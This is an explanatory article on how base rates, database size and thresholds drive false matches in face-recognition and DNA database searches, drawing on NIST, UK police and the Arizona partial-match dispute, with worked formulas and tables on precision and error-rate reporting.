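# Base rates and false matches in AI searches of very large identity databases

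## What does a search of an identity database do?

A face search compares a photograph of an unknown person with a large database of photographs of people already on record. Police forces use these searches to identify people in security-camera footage, border agencies to spot people on a list, and licensing offices to catch people holding two licences. Software ranks the stored photographs by their similarity to the new one, and staff treat the closest as possible matches. Some of these matches are false, meaning that the photographs show different people whose faces the software rates as similar. The number of false matches depends on the software, the size of the database, the number of searches, and the base rate, which is the share of searches in which the person sought is in the database. If an agency announces a thousand matches without those other figures, the public has little basis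 for judging them. Searches of DNA databases raise the same difficulty, and statisticians and lawyers have argued at length about how much a match from such a search is worth.

Specialists call the photograph of the unknown person the probe. The database is the set of stored, named photographs, which face-recognition papers call the gallery. A person is enrolled if their photograph is in the database.

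### From a photograph to a score

A face recognition algorithm has three parts, according to *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), a review by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. A detector finds the face in the picture, then usually rotates, crops and resizes it. A feature extractor turns the cropped face into a set of numbers called a template. A comparator takes two templates and computes a similarity score, a single number that is high when the faces are alike.

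Most of the difficulty lies in the feature extractor. Systems of the 1960s used distances that a person had marked on the photograph, such as the width of the mouth. Modern ones use a neural network, a long chain of simple calculations whose settings the developer has tuned on photographs of many thousands or millions of people. The tuning pushes the network to produce similar numbers for two photographs of one person, whatever the lighting, pose or age, and dissimilar numbers for two different people. The network works on a small picture, typically between 112 and 256 pixels a side, which is too coarse to show skin pores or single hairs. Unlike the width of a mouth, the numbers it produces have no plain meaning, and every developer has its own format. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 203 algorithms for its *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), and their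 templates ranged from under 100 bytes to more than four kilobytes.

Comparing two templates is simple by contrast. The comparator treats each template as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number, and measures the distance or angle between the arrows. If templates had only two numbers, the cosine of the angle between (3, 4) and (4, 3) would be (3×4 + 4×3) / (5×5) = 0.96, close to the maximum of 1, so the faces would be very similar. For (3, 4) and (4, −3), the cosine would be 0. Real templates are far longer, and developers generally keep their exact formula secret.

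Each developer chooses its own scale for the score, so a score of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance that the two photographs show the same person. *Face Recognition*, a set of NIST slides (Grother, 2026), lists the scores that four algorithms gave to photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. An algorithm from 2024 returned 6803.72 and one from 2025 returned 0.4118. Both are very strong matches, because fewer than one in two million pairs of different people would score so high. An algorithm from 2014 failed to match him, although its score of 0.562 was higher than the 2025 algorithm's. A low score does not show that the photographs are of different people, because a blurred photograph also scores low against a sharp one of the same person.

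The system reports a pair as matching when its score is at or above a threshold. The system's owner sets this threshold as a matter of policy, since the mathematics does not determine it. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but more misses.

### One comparison or millions

The simplest use of a score is to check a claimed identity. A phone that unlocks by face recognition makes a one-to-one comparison between the face in front of it and the one on file. The error rate that matters for security is the false match rate (FMR), the share of comparisons between two different people that score at or above the threshold. Apple puts the rate for its Face ID at about one in a million, as Grother notes, and warns that it is higher for twins, siblings who look alike and children under 13.

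A one-to-many search starts with no claimed identity. In the usual design, the software compares the probe's template with every template in the database and returns the highest-scoring entries as a ranked candidate list. The National Academies describe an algorithm that searches 12 million entries in a few tens of milliseconds on an ordinary processor. But each additional stored face is another chance for a stranger to score above the threshold, so a false match rate that is harmless on a phone may cause problems in a national database.

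Searches therefore need their own error rates, which depend on whether the person in the probe is enrolled. A search is mated if that person is enrolled and non-mated if not. Suppose a police force searches 1,000 images from security cameras, and 300 of them show people who are in the database. The force has run 300 mated and 700 non-mated searches, so its base rate is 30%. If 285 of the mated searches return the right person, the true positive identification rate (TPIR) is 95%, and the other 15 are misses. If 14 of the non-mated searches return at least one candidate at or above the threshold, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) is 2%.

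The force in this example can count its searches and candidates, but it does not know which searches were mated. A laboratory does know, because it chooses the probes, so TPIR and FPIR come from tests. No test of the software can supply the base rate, which depends on where and why a search is run.

Advertised accuracy figures usually cover only mated searches, in which the person is in the database. In a database of police photographs of 12 million people, the leading algorithms of 2023 return the right entry in 99.9% of mated searches with good photographs, according to the National Academies. That figure does not cover searches for people who are not in the database.

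*Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), by the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, tested the Cognitec algorithm that British police use on their national database. The probe photographs came from the Metropolitan Police's 2022 test of another company's algorithm and showed 401 people from acting and extras agencies and the police cadets. The laboratory ran 3,513 mated searches, for people who were in the test database, and 3,914 non-mated searches, for people who were not. The database held about 180,000 images, most of them police custody photographs. Results at five thresholds show how much false matches increase as missed matches fall.

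| Threshold | Mated searches that return the right person (TPIR) | Non-mated searches that return somebody (FPIR) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.70 raises the share of enrolled people found by less than one percentage point, but it increases the share of non-mated searches that point to an innocent person twelvefold. These rates hold for this algorithm, a database of this size, and photographs that were mostly sharp and well posed, whereas street camera footage is often neither.

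### Threshold search and fixed-length list

An agency can run a one-to-many search in two ways. In a threshold search, the system returns only candidates that score at or above a set threshold, and returns an empty list if there are none. In a fixed-length search, the system returns the best eight, or fifty, or two hundred candidates, whatever their scores. Grother illustrates the difference with a search whose top scores are 3.142, 2.998 and 1.626. A reviewer sees only the first candidate if the threshold is 3.0, but sees seven more, down to a score of 0.016, if the system returns a fixed list of eight.

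A search that returns a fixed-length list fills it with the photographs most similar to the probe, even if the person in the probe isn't in the database. Every non-mated search therefore returns a full list of the wrong people, and the false positive identification rate is 100%, as NIST points out. A mated search also returns the wrong people, since at most one person on the list is the right one.

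Investigators still have a reason to prefer the list. When the probe is poor, the true match may score no higher than strangers do, and a threshold would discard it. According to the National Academies, criminal investigations usually run without a threshold for this reason. In one example from the National Academies, NIST searched a heavily blurred photograph against 12 million people. Only two algorithms found the right person, and they ranked him 16th and 42nd. A detective with no other lead may well want that list of 50, but someone then has to rule out the strangers on it, and how well people do this is a separate question.

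British police have used something in between, a candidate list with a threshold applied to it. In *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, Wilding and Boffey report on National Police Chiefs' Council documents they obtained, which show how much the threshold affects the results. The council learned in September 2024 that the system gave more false candidates for some groups than for others, and ordered a higher threshold. The share of searches that returned a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the change the next month. The two percentages do not show which setting was better, because they do not separate the true leads lost from the false ones removed.

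The council and the Home Office, the British interior ministry, declined to tell the reporters which threshold is in force. The government's *Summary* (2025) of the laboratory's test reports that the algorithm finds an enrolled person in over 99% of searches at the setting police use. In the table above, that rate fits a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, the range in which false candidates are no longer rare. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) states that a replacement algorithm will be available for forces to roll out from 2027.

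### Three uses

In the most familiar use, police investigating a crime take a face from a security camera, a phone, a doorbell or social media and search for it among photographs of people they have arrested. British forces run about 25,000 such searches of the national database a month. The person in the image may or may not have been arrested before, so the base rate could be almost anything. A false match harms someone in the database, who may have been nowhere near the crime and does not know that the search took place. It does no direct harm to the person in the image.

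Watchlist scanning reverses the proportions. Cameras film passers-by, and the software searches each face against a short list of people whom the police want to find. Every passer-by is a probe, nearly every search is non-mated, and the correct result is nearly always an empty list, so operators set a high threshold. The British government's factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) gives an 89% chance of recognising a person on the list (the TPIR) and, at worst, a 1 in 6,000 chance of a false alert (the FPIR) with a watchlist of 10,000 images. The person at risk is now the passer-by, whom an officer may stop on the spot. The base rate can be very low. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) describes a trial on London's railways in which the police scanned more than 500,000 faces, had one false match, and made no arrests directly from the technology.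 Very few wanted people can have walked past, unless the system missed most of those who did.

In the third use, an agency compares its database with itself to find one person enrolled under two names or the same person stored twice. A licensing office can do this one applicant at a time, by searching each new photograph against those it already holds. It can also compare every photograph with every other, which takes N(N − 1)/2 comparisons for N photographs. That is 499,500 for a thousand photographs and about 72 trillion for 12 million. Most people are in such a database once, so again almost every comparison is between two different people. Removing duplicates is also a routine step in building a database. *Interpol builds huge database and IDs 126 terrorist suspects from face biometrics* (Burt, 2026) reports that Interpol, the international police organisation, used AI scripts to do this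 while assembling a large collection of faces. Undetected duplicates can also distort accuracy tests. If one man is on file under two names, a correct match between his photographs looks like a false match between two people.

### Counting images and counting people

The UK Police National Database holds approximately 19 million searchable custody images, according to the government's *Summary*. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, puts the figure at over 16.5 million "facial records", but it is unclear what counts as one record. Civil systems can be larger. In 2018, NIST launched the tests behind its 2019 report, partly to measure how well algorithms handle duplicate and background checks, where a database may cover up to 100 million people.

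The 19 million images cover fewer than 19 million people, because someone the police have arrested four times may have four photographs on file. The National Physical Laboratory test included about 180,000 custody photographs of 116,000 people, or 1.6 each. NIST's main test set had 26.6 million photographs of 12.3 million people, or 2.2 each. At those ratios, 19 million images would represent roughly 9 to 12 million people, though neither set was designed to match the British database.

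Operators deliberately keep extra photographs of the same person, since a search is more likely to find someone when one of several pictures resembles the probe. The extra photographs also raise the risk of a false match for an enrolled person who is innocent of the crime in question. A man with six custody images could be falsely matched on any of the six, though these six chances are closely related.

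## How many false matches should be expected as a database grows?

Each stored photograph gives a search one more chance to go wrong. Suppose that the person in the probe is not in the database, and that the software compares the probe with one stranger. It reports a match with probability FMR, and reports nothing with probability 1 − FMR. To return an empty list from a database of N people, it has to report nothing N times running. If the comparisons are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the next, the probability of this is (1 − FMR) multiplied by itself N times. In every other case the search returns at least one wrong person, which gives

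FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* gives this formula and a simpler approximation, FPIR ≈ N × FMR, which works when the FMR is far below 1/N. N × FMR is the average number of false matches per search, while FPIR is the share of searches that return at least one. The two are nearly equal when N × FMR is small, because hardly any searches then return more than one false match. As the database grows, some searches return several, and N × FMR overstates the share of searches affected. Once N exceeds 1/FMR, the approximation gives an impossible share of more than 100%.

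With an FMR of one in a million, the rate Apple gives for unlocking a phone, the two formulas give these results:

| People in the database | Wrong candidates expected per search (N × FMR) | Non-mated searches that return somebody (FPIR) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 180,000 | 0.18 | 16.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63.2% |
| 12,000,000 | 12 | over 99.99% |

At 12 million people, only about six non-mated searches in a million would come back empty, and the average search would return 12 strangers.

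The same formula gives the FMR needed to meet a target FPIR. To keep the FPIR at 0.1% with 12 million people enrolled, the FMR has to be about 0.001 / 12,000,000, or 8 in 100 billion, which is 1/12,000 of the phone's FMR.

A threshold that suits one database may therefore be wrong for another. The British government puts the false alert rate for live watchlists at most at one per 6,000 faces with 10,000 images on the list, which implies an FMR of about one in 60 million. If the police searched a database of 12 million people at the same threshold, they could expect an average of 0.2 wrong candidates per search and an FPIR of 18%. An operator whose database grows has to keep raising the threshold to hold the FPIR steady, and each increase makes the system miss some correct matches.

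### Many searches, and groups that differ

An agency that runs S searches of N people makes S × N comparisons, and the expected number of wrong candidates is S × N × FMR. At the British rate of 25,000 searches a month, a database of 12 million people would mean 300 billion comparisons. If every search were non-mated, an FMR of 8 in 100 billion would yield 24 wrong candidates a month, and an FMR of one in a million would yield 300,000. Even with an FPIR of only 0.1%, the chance of at least one false match in 1,000 non-mated searches is 63%.

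So far the FMR has been a single number. In practice it depends on who is in the two photographs, because face recognition software confuses people of the same sex, age group and ancestry more often than people who differ in these respects. NIST handles this with a table of rates, one for each pair of groups. Write FMRᵢⱼ for the false match rate between a probe from group i and a stored photograph from group j, and nⱼ for the number of people from group j in the database. When the rates are small, the rate for probes from group i is

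FPIRᵢ ≈ FMRᵢ₁ × n₁ + FMRᵢ₂ × n₂ + …

with one term for every group. In matrix notation this is FPIR = FMR · n, where n lists the sizes of the groups.

Take a database of a million people and an algorithm that falsely matches two men at a rate of 1 in 100 million, two women at 4 in 100 million, and a man with a woman at 1 in a billion. If half the database is male, the FPIR is

- for men: 500,000 × 0.00000001 + 500,000 × 0.000000001 = 0.55%
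- for women: 500,000 × 0.00000004 + 500,000 × 0.000000001 = 2.05%

If the database is instead 90% male, as a police database might be, the FPIR rises to 0.91% for men and falls to 0.49% for women. The algorithm is still four times as likely to confuse two women as two men, but a search for a man is nearly twice as likely to return a wrong person as a search for a woman, because the database contains nine times as many men as women.

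The number of people affected also depends on whom the police search for. If 9,000 of 10,000 non-mated searches are for men, about 82 false matches are expected in searches for men (9,000 × 0.91%) and 5 in searches for women (1,000 × 0.49%). An algorithm that passes a fairness test on pairs of photographs may therefore produce very unequal results in a search. This is largely not a problem for fingerprints and irises. According to NIST, specialists widely assume that false match rates for fingerprints and irises do not depend on demographic group, and therefore that only the total size of the database matters.

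In *Demographic Fairness in Face Identification*, Drozdowski, Rathgeb and Busch (2021) checked the group formula against real searches. They used MORPH, a research collection of police photographs with about 13,000 people after cleaning, and ArcFace, an open-source algorithm. In one-to-one comparisons, false matches were almost four times as frequent between women as between men, and about a tenth as frequent between people of different sexes as between people of the same sex. They then built databases that were balanced, 75% one sex, or 90% one sex. When men made up 90%, the false positive rate for men exceeded the rate for women, as in the example above. The formula predicted the ratio between the two rates very closely but somewhat overestimated the rates themselves.

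### Where the formula goes wrong

The overestimate is consistent with the comparisons not being independent. All the comparisons in a search share one probe, and some probes are more likely than others to produce false matches. For instance, Grother shows that an image of only 32 by 24 pixels can score high against a photo of a different person.

Suppose that the FMR averages one in a million, but that nine probes in ten never produce a false match while the tenth does so at a rate of ten in a million. In a database of 180,000, searches with the error-prone probes return at least one false match 83% of the time, so the overall FPIR is 8.3%, about half what the formula gives. The average number of false matches is still 0.18 per search, but they are all concentrated in a tenth of the searches. N × FMR therefore estimates the number of false matches more reliably than the full formula estimates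 the number of searches that return one.

British figures suggest that the overestimate can be large. In the National Physical Laboratory's test, 2.7% of non-mated searches returned at least one candidate at a threshold of 0.80, with about 180,000 images in the database. That implies an FMR of about 1.5 in 10 million. At that rate, searches of the 19 million images in the national database would return nearly three wrong candidates each on average, and the FPIR would be 94%. Yet before the police briefly raised their threshold in 2024, only 56% of searches returned any potential match, right or wrong. The 94% is an extrapolation, and the comparison is rough because the police threshold is not public, street images differ from test photographs, and several images of the same person are not independent chances of a false match.

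Relatives, however, raise the number of false matches above what the FMR predicts. Testers usually estimate an FMR from pairs of unrelated people, and a pair drawn at random from millions is almost never a pair of twins. But a search of a large database compares a person with everyone in it, which may well include that person's twin. In tests with 12 million police photographs, Grother finds that some pairs of supposedly different people score as high as true matches, and attributes this to twins and siblings, and to people whom the police have enrolled under two identities.

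According to Grother, about 0.7% of Americans have an identical twin and 2.4% have a fraternal twin. In a driver's licence database that covers most adults, most identical twins would have their twin on file. If the algorithm cannot distinguish them, about 0.7% of non-mated searches would return the twin, which is seven times the 0.1% target calculated above. Raising the threshold to reduce false matches between strangers would do little to prevent these matches between twins.

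Some algorithms do not follow the formula. Most carry out a search as N separate comparisons, but NIST reports that a significant minority do not, and that some of these limit the highest wrong scores so that the FPIR stays flat as the database grows. NIST cites an algorithm from SenseTime as one that follows the formula and an algorithm from NEC as one that does not. For algorithms like NEC's, the only way to learn the FPIR is to run searches and count how many return a false match.

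With a flat FPIR, an operator does not need to reset the threshold each time the database grows. But if a larger database contains more people who resemble the probe, an algorithm that reports no more of them must in effect require a closer resemblance, so it will probably miss more true matches.

### The best wrong score

The formula describes searches with a threshold, but many criminal investigations use none. Without a threshold, a search returns the highest of N scores. That score tends to rise with N, so the best wrong candidate tends to score higher in a larger database. *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification* (2023) shows that the best wrong scores from searches centre on a higher similarity than the scores of ordinary pairs of different people.

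Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, measured the effect with the face recognition model ArcFace and police photographs of Black men. They searched for eight men after removing them from the database, and recorded the score of the most similar stranger. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, that score averaged 0.18 with 500 images in the database, 0.25 with 5,000 and 0.41 with 24,000. In the same experiment, volunteers who had studied the man's face picked the stranger from a lineup more than twice as often when he came from the largest database.

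The direction of the effect is clear, but eight probes are too few to establish its size. Only the difference between the smallest and the largest database was statistically significant. The largest database also came from a later release of the photograph collection, so size was not the only difference. Police databases are hundreds or thousands of times larger, and these three data points are a poor basis for predicting the highest score a wrong match would get in one.

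Other studies count how often a wrong person scores higher than the right one. *Biometric Performance as a Function of Gallery Size* (2019) finds that the share of mated searches that rank the right person first falls linearly with the logarithm of the database size, so each tenfold increase lowers it by about the same number of percentage points. The fall was steep in *The MegaFace Benchmark* (Kemelmacher-Shlizerman, Seitz and colleagues, 2015), an early and widely used test. Algorithms that ranked the right person first more than 95% of the time among about ten strangers did so 35% to 75% of the time among a million.

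Leading algorithms now do far better than that in databases of 12 million, at least with good photographs. Better algorithms raise the right person's score well above that of the highest-scoring stranger. But when the right person isn't in the database, a stranger still ranks first, and on average that stranger looks more like the probe in a database of 12 million than in one of 12,000. Argueta and colleagues add that the number of people from the probe's own demographic group matters most. Doubling the number of men in a database makes searches for men harder but hardly affects searches for women.

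### Comparing a database with itself

When an agency searches its own database for duplicates, the expected number of false matches is the FMR times the number of pairs. With one photograph per person, that is

FMR × N(N − 1)/2

When every record in a database is compared with every other, doubling the database roughly quadruples the expected number of false matches. The birthday problem is the classic illustration. In a room of 23 people, the chance that somebody shares one particular person's birthday is about 6%. The chance that at least two people share a birthday is just over 50%, because 23 people make 253 pairs and a match on any date counts.

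A database of 12 million people contains 72 trillion pairs. At the same strict FMR of 8 in 100 billion, comparing every pair would produce about 6,000 false matches. A single non-mated search at this FMR returns a false match about one time in a thousand, but comparing every pair is in effect 12 million searches, with each pair counted once. To expect only one false match, the agency would need an FMR of one in 72 trillion.

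Forensic DNA databases gave rise to a public dispute over exactly this arithmetic, with better data than any face database has yet supplied.

### The Arizona search

In 2001, DNA profiles in American police databases recorded a pair of numbers for each of 13 places on the chromosomes, called loci. That year Kathryn Troyer, an analyst at Arizona's state crime laboratory, noticed two felons whose numbers matched at nine of the 13 loci. One was Black and the other white, so they were unlikely to be related. The FBI put the odds of unrelated people sharing those numbers at 1 in 113 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FBI resists scrutiny of 'matches'* (2008). Troyer presented the pair on a conference poster, and her laboratory warned that a match at nine loci could point investigators to the wrong person. At the time, many states searched on nine loci or fewer.

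Bicka Barlow, a defence lawyer in San Francisco, came across the poster's description three years later. Her client was facing trial for an old rape and murder after a database search found that his DNA matched at nine loci. The prosecutor put the odds of a coincidence at 1 in 108 trillion. Barlow obtained a court order for a full comparison of Arizona's database. In November 2005 the state reported that among 65,493 profiles, 122 pairs matched at nine loci, 20 at ten, one at 11 and one at 12. The pairs that matched at 11 and 12 loci were relatives.

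The 144 matching pairs understandably alarmed people, because juries were hearing of odds in the billions and trillions and the database had only about as many profiles as a small town has people. That same year, Fred Bieber, a Harvard DNA expert, testified that he had seen a nine-locus match only once, between brothers. The mathematician Keith Devlin pointed out that about one profile in 228 matched another at nine or more loci, and argued that this contradicted the official figures.

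Brenner (2007), in *Arizona DNA Database Matches*, worked out how many pairs to expect. Two unrelated people have the same numbers at a given locus about once in 13.66 times on average. If the loci are independent, the probability of matching at nine particular loci and differing at the other four is

(1/13.66)⁹ × (1 − 1/13.66)⁴ ≈ 1 in 22 billion

Two things then multiply this tiny probability. The 65,493 profiles form 2.14 billion pairs. And the search accepted a match at any nine loci, which one can choose from 13 in 715 ways. Multiplying 2.14 billion by 715 gives about 1.5 trillion chances for a nine-locus match, and 1.5 trillion divided by 22 billion is roughly 68. The same method gives the other rows:

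| Loci that match | Pairs expected among unrelated people | Pairs found |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 68 | 122 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 20 |
| 11 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 12 | 0.0006 | 1 |

The calculation removes most of the reason for alarm, because it shows that dozens of matches should be expected, where someone considering only the 1 in 22 billion figure and the 65,000 people would expect none. An ordinary search is very different. If a crime sample has nine readable loci, the search compares that one set of nine with 65,493 profiles. On Brenner's averages, the chance that it matches any unrelated person in the database is about 4 in a million.

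The remaining excess grows with the number of loci, from less than twofold at nine to ninefold at ten. Brenner attributes it to relatives. If multiplying the probabilities for each locus were badly wrong, the expected count at nine loci should be far off too, and it is not. Relatives fit the pattern because they share much of their profiles. In *The Rarity of DNA Profiles*, Weir (2007) calculates that two unrelated people match at all 13 loci with a probability of about 2 in 100 trillion, and two full siblings with a probability of about 5 in a million. A few brothers in the database would hardly change the total number of pairs, but could account for most of the pairs that match at ten or more loci.

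In *Can simple population genetic models reconcile partial match frequencies*, Mueller (2008) could reproduce Arizona's counts of both nine-locus and ten-locus matches only by simulating siblings together with subgroups whose members share ancestry, and only within a fairly narrow range of combinations. The simulated databases held 65,493 people with the ethnic mix of Arizona's prisons. Without relatives or subgroups, they averaged 100 nine-locus matches and only 3.9 ten-locus matches. Adding subgroups raised these averages to 154 and 6, which meant too many nine-locus matches and still too few ten-locus matches. Adding siblings alone also produced too many nine-locus matches before the ten-locus count came near the observed 20.

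Part of the disagreement is about how to model shared ancestry. At the high setting that forensic scientists use to be cautious, Weir's formula predicts 20 ten-locus matches, the same as the number found, but 538 nine-locus matches, more than four times the number found. Mueller objects that the formula treats every pair as members of the same subgroup, when most pairs in a state database are not. That seems right for an all-pairs search. It leaves brothers in the database as a plausible explanation for the Arizona excess, but nobody has confirmed this by finding out which of the pairs were brothers.

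Kaye and Sensabaugh recount in *Reference Guide on DNA Identification Evidence* that researchers in New Zealand compared all 10,907 profiles in the national DNA database, which then used six loci, with one another. That made 59 million pairs, and at a theoretical match probability of 1 in 50 million, the researchers expected about one match. They found ten. Eight were between twins or brothers, and one came from a man who had given a second sample under another name. The tenth pair were apparently unrelated, so the number of coincidental matches was close to the prediction.

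### The fight over other databases

Defence lawyers elsewhere asked for "Arizona searches" of their own states' databases, and the FBI, which runs the national system, tried to stop the searches. The Los Angeles Times found that Thomas Callaghan, who headed the FBI's database unit, urged states to object that the searches would breach offenders' privacy and tie up computers, and could lead to a state's expulsion from the national system. Courts in California and some other states accepted such arguments, but judges in Illinois and Maryland did not.

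The Illinois search found 903 pairs that matched at nine or more loci among about 220,000 profiles. Compared with Arizona, Illinois had 3.4 times as many profiles, 11 times as many possible pairs and six times as many matches. Maryland, with fewer than 30,000 profiles, found 32 matching pairs, three of them identical at all 13 loci. Those three were most likely duplicates, twins or brothers, but the state never checked.

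*Clarification of Statistical Issues Related to the Operation of CODIS*, by Budowle, Planz, Callaghan and colleagues, presents the FBI's scientific case on CODIS, the national DNA database system. Its birthday argument is correct. The paper also argues that offender databases cannot test the official statistics, because they contain unknown numbers of relatives and duplicates and do not record which population group a profile comes from. These are real difficulties. But the paper claims both that partial matches would support current practice and that any result from such a study would be "meaningless", and it is hard to see how both can be true.

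Brenner thought the Arizona data vindicated the official method, but still rejected the FBI's objection. He argued that if a reasonable allowance for relatives could not explain an excess of matches, defendants would be entitled to use it. Kaye, in *Trawling DNA Databases for Partial Matches*, also finds the claims of a dramatic excess exaggerated and the arguments against research unpersuasive, and recommends releasing anonymised records.

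Illinois was the first state with a law that allows courts to order these searches, according to *You Call That a Coincidence?* (2014) by Kozicki and Walsh, two public defenders in Chicago. The paper lists results from the state, including 1,936 pairs of profiles that matched at 13 loci. In 17 of those pairs, further loci indicated two different people. The laboratory had combined profiles tested at different numbers of loci and had not checked the results for twins or repeat entries, so the list cannot show how many unrelated people match.

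### Looking for duplicate faces

A licensing office that searches for people with two licences faces the same problem as the Arizona DNA database, but with a less exact method. DNA laboratories can count matching loci and test more of them when in doubt. A face search produces only a similarity score, and two photographs of the same person never match perfectly.

In a hypothetical licence database of 12 million people, with one photograph each, an algorithm with an FMR of 8 in 100 billion would be expected to produce about 6,000 false pairs of unrelated people. If 0.7% of the licence holders are identical twins, and both twins of each pair hold licences, there would also be 42,000 pairs of twins. If 5,000 people hold a second licence under a false name, and the algorithm flags all the twins and frauds, the office would have about 53,000 matching pairs, of which fewer than one in ten would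 be frauds. With an FMR of one in a million, there would be 72 million false pairs, and the frauds would be very hard to find among them.

Searching each new applicant's photograph as it comes in spreads the false matches over time but does not reduce their number. By the time the office has enrolled 12 million people, it has made the same 72 trillion comparisons over many years. With the database at that size, a million new applicants a year would bring about 1,000 false candidates annually, not counting twins, and one clerk could review that many pairs of photographs in a year. But comparing everyone in a database of 100 million people, the largest that NIST had in mind for its 2019 tests, would yield over 400,000 false pairs at the same FMR.

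Even a correct match does not necessarily indicate fraud. Brenner notes that the national DNA database contains many perfect matches, mainly because different states have enrolled the same offender, or one state has enrolled him under different names. A licence database may likewise hold two records for a woman who changed her name.

The number of matches also depends on what is counted, especially where one person may appear many times, as in a telecom regulator's search for SIM cards registered to one face under several names. A fraudster with 100 registrations produces 4,950 matching pairs, so the regulator could correctly report one person, 100 SIM cards or 4,950 matches. If the software then groups linked photographs, one false link between the fraudster and a stranger can add all of the stranger's SIM cards to the suspect group.

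## How likely is a reported match to be right, and what does a headline count leave out?

An expected number of false matches is hard to judge without the number of correct matches beside it. Precision, the share of reported matches that are correct, combines the two, and it follows from the base rate, the TPIR and the FPIR. Write b for the base rate. In a share b × TPIR of all searches, the software finds the right person. In a share (1 − b) × FPIR, it returns somebody although the person sought is not in the database. So

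precision = (b × TPIR) / (b × TPIR + (1 − b) × FPIR)

The share of reported matches that are right depends on how many of the people sought are enrolled, even if the software, database and threshold stay the same. Suppose a police force runs 10,000 searches with a TPIR of 95% and an FPIR of 2%. If half the people sought are enrolled, the software finds 4,750 of those 5,000 and returns a stranger in 100 of the other 5,000 searches, so about 98% of its matches are right. If only 5% are enrolled, it finds 475 of 500 and returns a stranger in 190 of the other 9,500 searches, so about 71% are right.

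| Base rate | Correct matches | False matches | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,750 | 100 | 98% |
| 5% | 475 | 190 | 71% |
| 1% | 95 | 198 | 32% |
| 0.1% | about 10 | about 200 | 5% |

The number of false matches only doubles from the top of the table to the bottom. Precision collapses because the correct matches disappear.

The same calculation is easier with odds. The TPIR divided by the FPIR is 47.5. This is the likelihood ratio, and it means that a match is 47.5 times as probable if the person sought is enrolled than if not. Multiply the odds that the person is enrolled before the search by this ratio to get the odds after a match. At a base rate of 5%, the odds rise from 1 to 19 to 47.5 to 19, or 2.5 to 1, which is the 71% in the table. Half the matches are wrong when about one search in 48 is for an enrolled person.

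The formula makes the software look more accurate than it is, because it assumes that each search reports at most one match and that a search for an enrolled person never reports a stranger. If a search returns the right person and four others, only one candidate in five is correct.

In *Case study*, Murray gives students an extreme version of the problem. A database holds the driver's licence photographs of 4 million people, including the culprit. The software never misses a true match, and it falsely matches one pair of different people in 20,000. It therefore matches the culprit and about 200 innocent drivers, so a driver picked from the matches has a 0.5% chance of being the culprit. At a false match rate of 9%, which Murray gives for photographs taken off-angle or in poor light, about 360,000 innocent drivers would match. Murray then asks why the same algorithm is good enough to unlock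 a phone. The answer is that the base rate is high, because the person holding a phone is usually its owner. If the owner makes 99 of every 100 attempts, the odds that a successful attempt is the owner's are about 2 million to 1.

### A million faces on a street

Cameras that scan a crowd work at very low base rates. Suppose that police scan a million faces, that 100 of them belong to people on the watchlist, that the TPIR is 90%, and that the system gives one false alert per 10,000 faces. It produces 90 true alerts and about 100 false ones. Suppose also that officers looking at the screen reject half of the false alerts and none of the true ones, and stop everybody else. They stop 90 listed people and 50 others. The force could then publish any of these figures as its error rate:

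| False alerts or wrongful stops divided by | Calculation | "Error rate" |
|---|---|---|
| Faces scanned | 100 / 1,000,000 | 0.01% |
| Alerts | 100 / 190 | 53% |
| People stopped | 50 / 140 | 36% |

All three figures are correct, but they measure different things. Someone deciding whether to walk past the van needs the 0.01% figure. An officer who has just received an alert needs to know that more than half of alerts are wrong, and a court or oversight body weighing the stops needs the 36% figure.

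The rate per face is also the fairest way to compare two systems, because it hardly depends on how many listed people walk past. For the same reason, it doesn't show how likely an alert is to be right. If only ten listed people had passed, the system would have given nine true alerts and the same 100 false ones. The error rate per face would still be 0.01%, but 92% of alerts would be wrong.

Overall accuracy is an even worse guide. The system in this example makes 110 mistakes, including the ten listed people it misses, so it classifies 99.989% of faces correctly. A camera with no power would miss all 100 listed people but produce no false matches, giving it a higher accuracy of 99.99%.

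The Metropolitan Police, London's main force, and its critics disagreed about the error rate in 2019, after an independent report on the force's early trials. *Facial recognition*, by the biostatistician Lumley, explains how newspapers could report that four in five people identified were innocent while the force put its error rate at about one in 1,000. The system produced 42 matches. Staff rejected 16 by looking at the pictures, and officers found another 14 to be wrong by checking identity documents. They confirmed eight and never found the remaining four people. The newspapers counted those four as errors, which gave 34 wrong matches out of 42. Of the 22 people whose identity officers checked, 14 (64%) were the wrong person. The force divided its errors by the number of faces scanned. Lumley objects that, by this measure, its error rate would have been even lower if it had not used the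 software.

### London and Western Australia

Recent results are far better by every measure. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports that cameras scanned more than three million faces between September 2024 and September 2025 and gave ten false alerts, or 0.0003% of faces. Officers did not stop four of the ten people, and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. The deployments led to 962 arrests. If each arrest followed its own correct alert, there were at least 972 alerts, and at most about 1% of them were false. The South East Londoner puts the share of alerts that were false at 0.56% for 2025, down from 87.5% in 2020. The Metropolitan Police's later statement, *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*, reports 12 false alerts in a year, also from more than three million faces.

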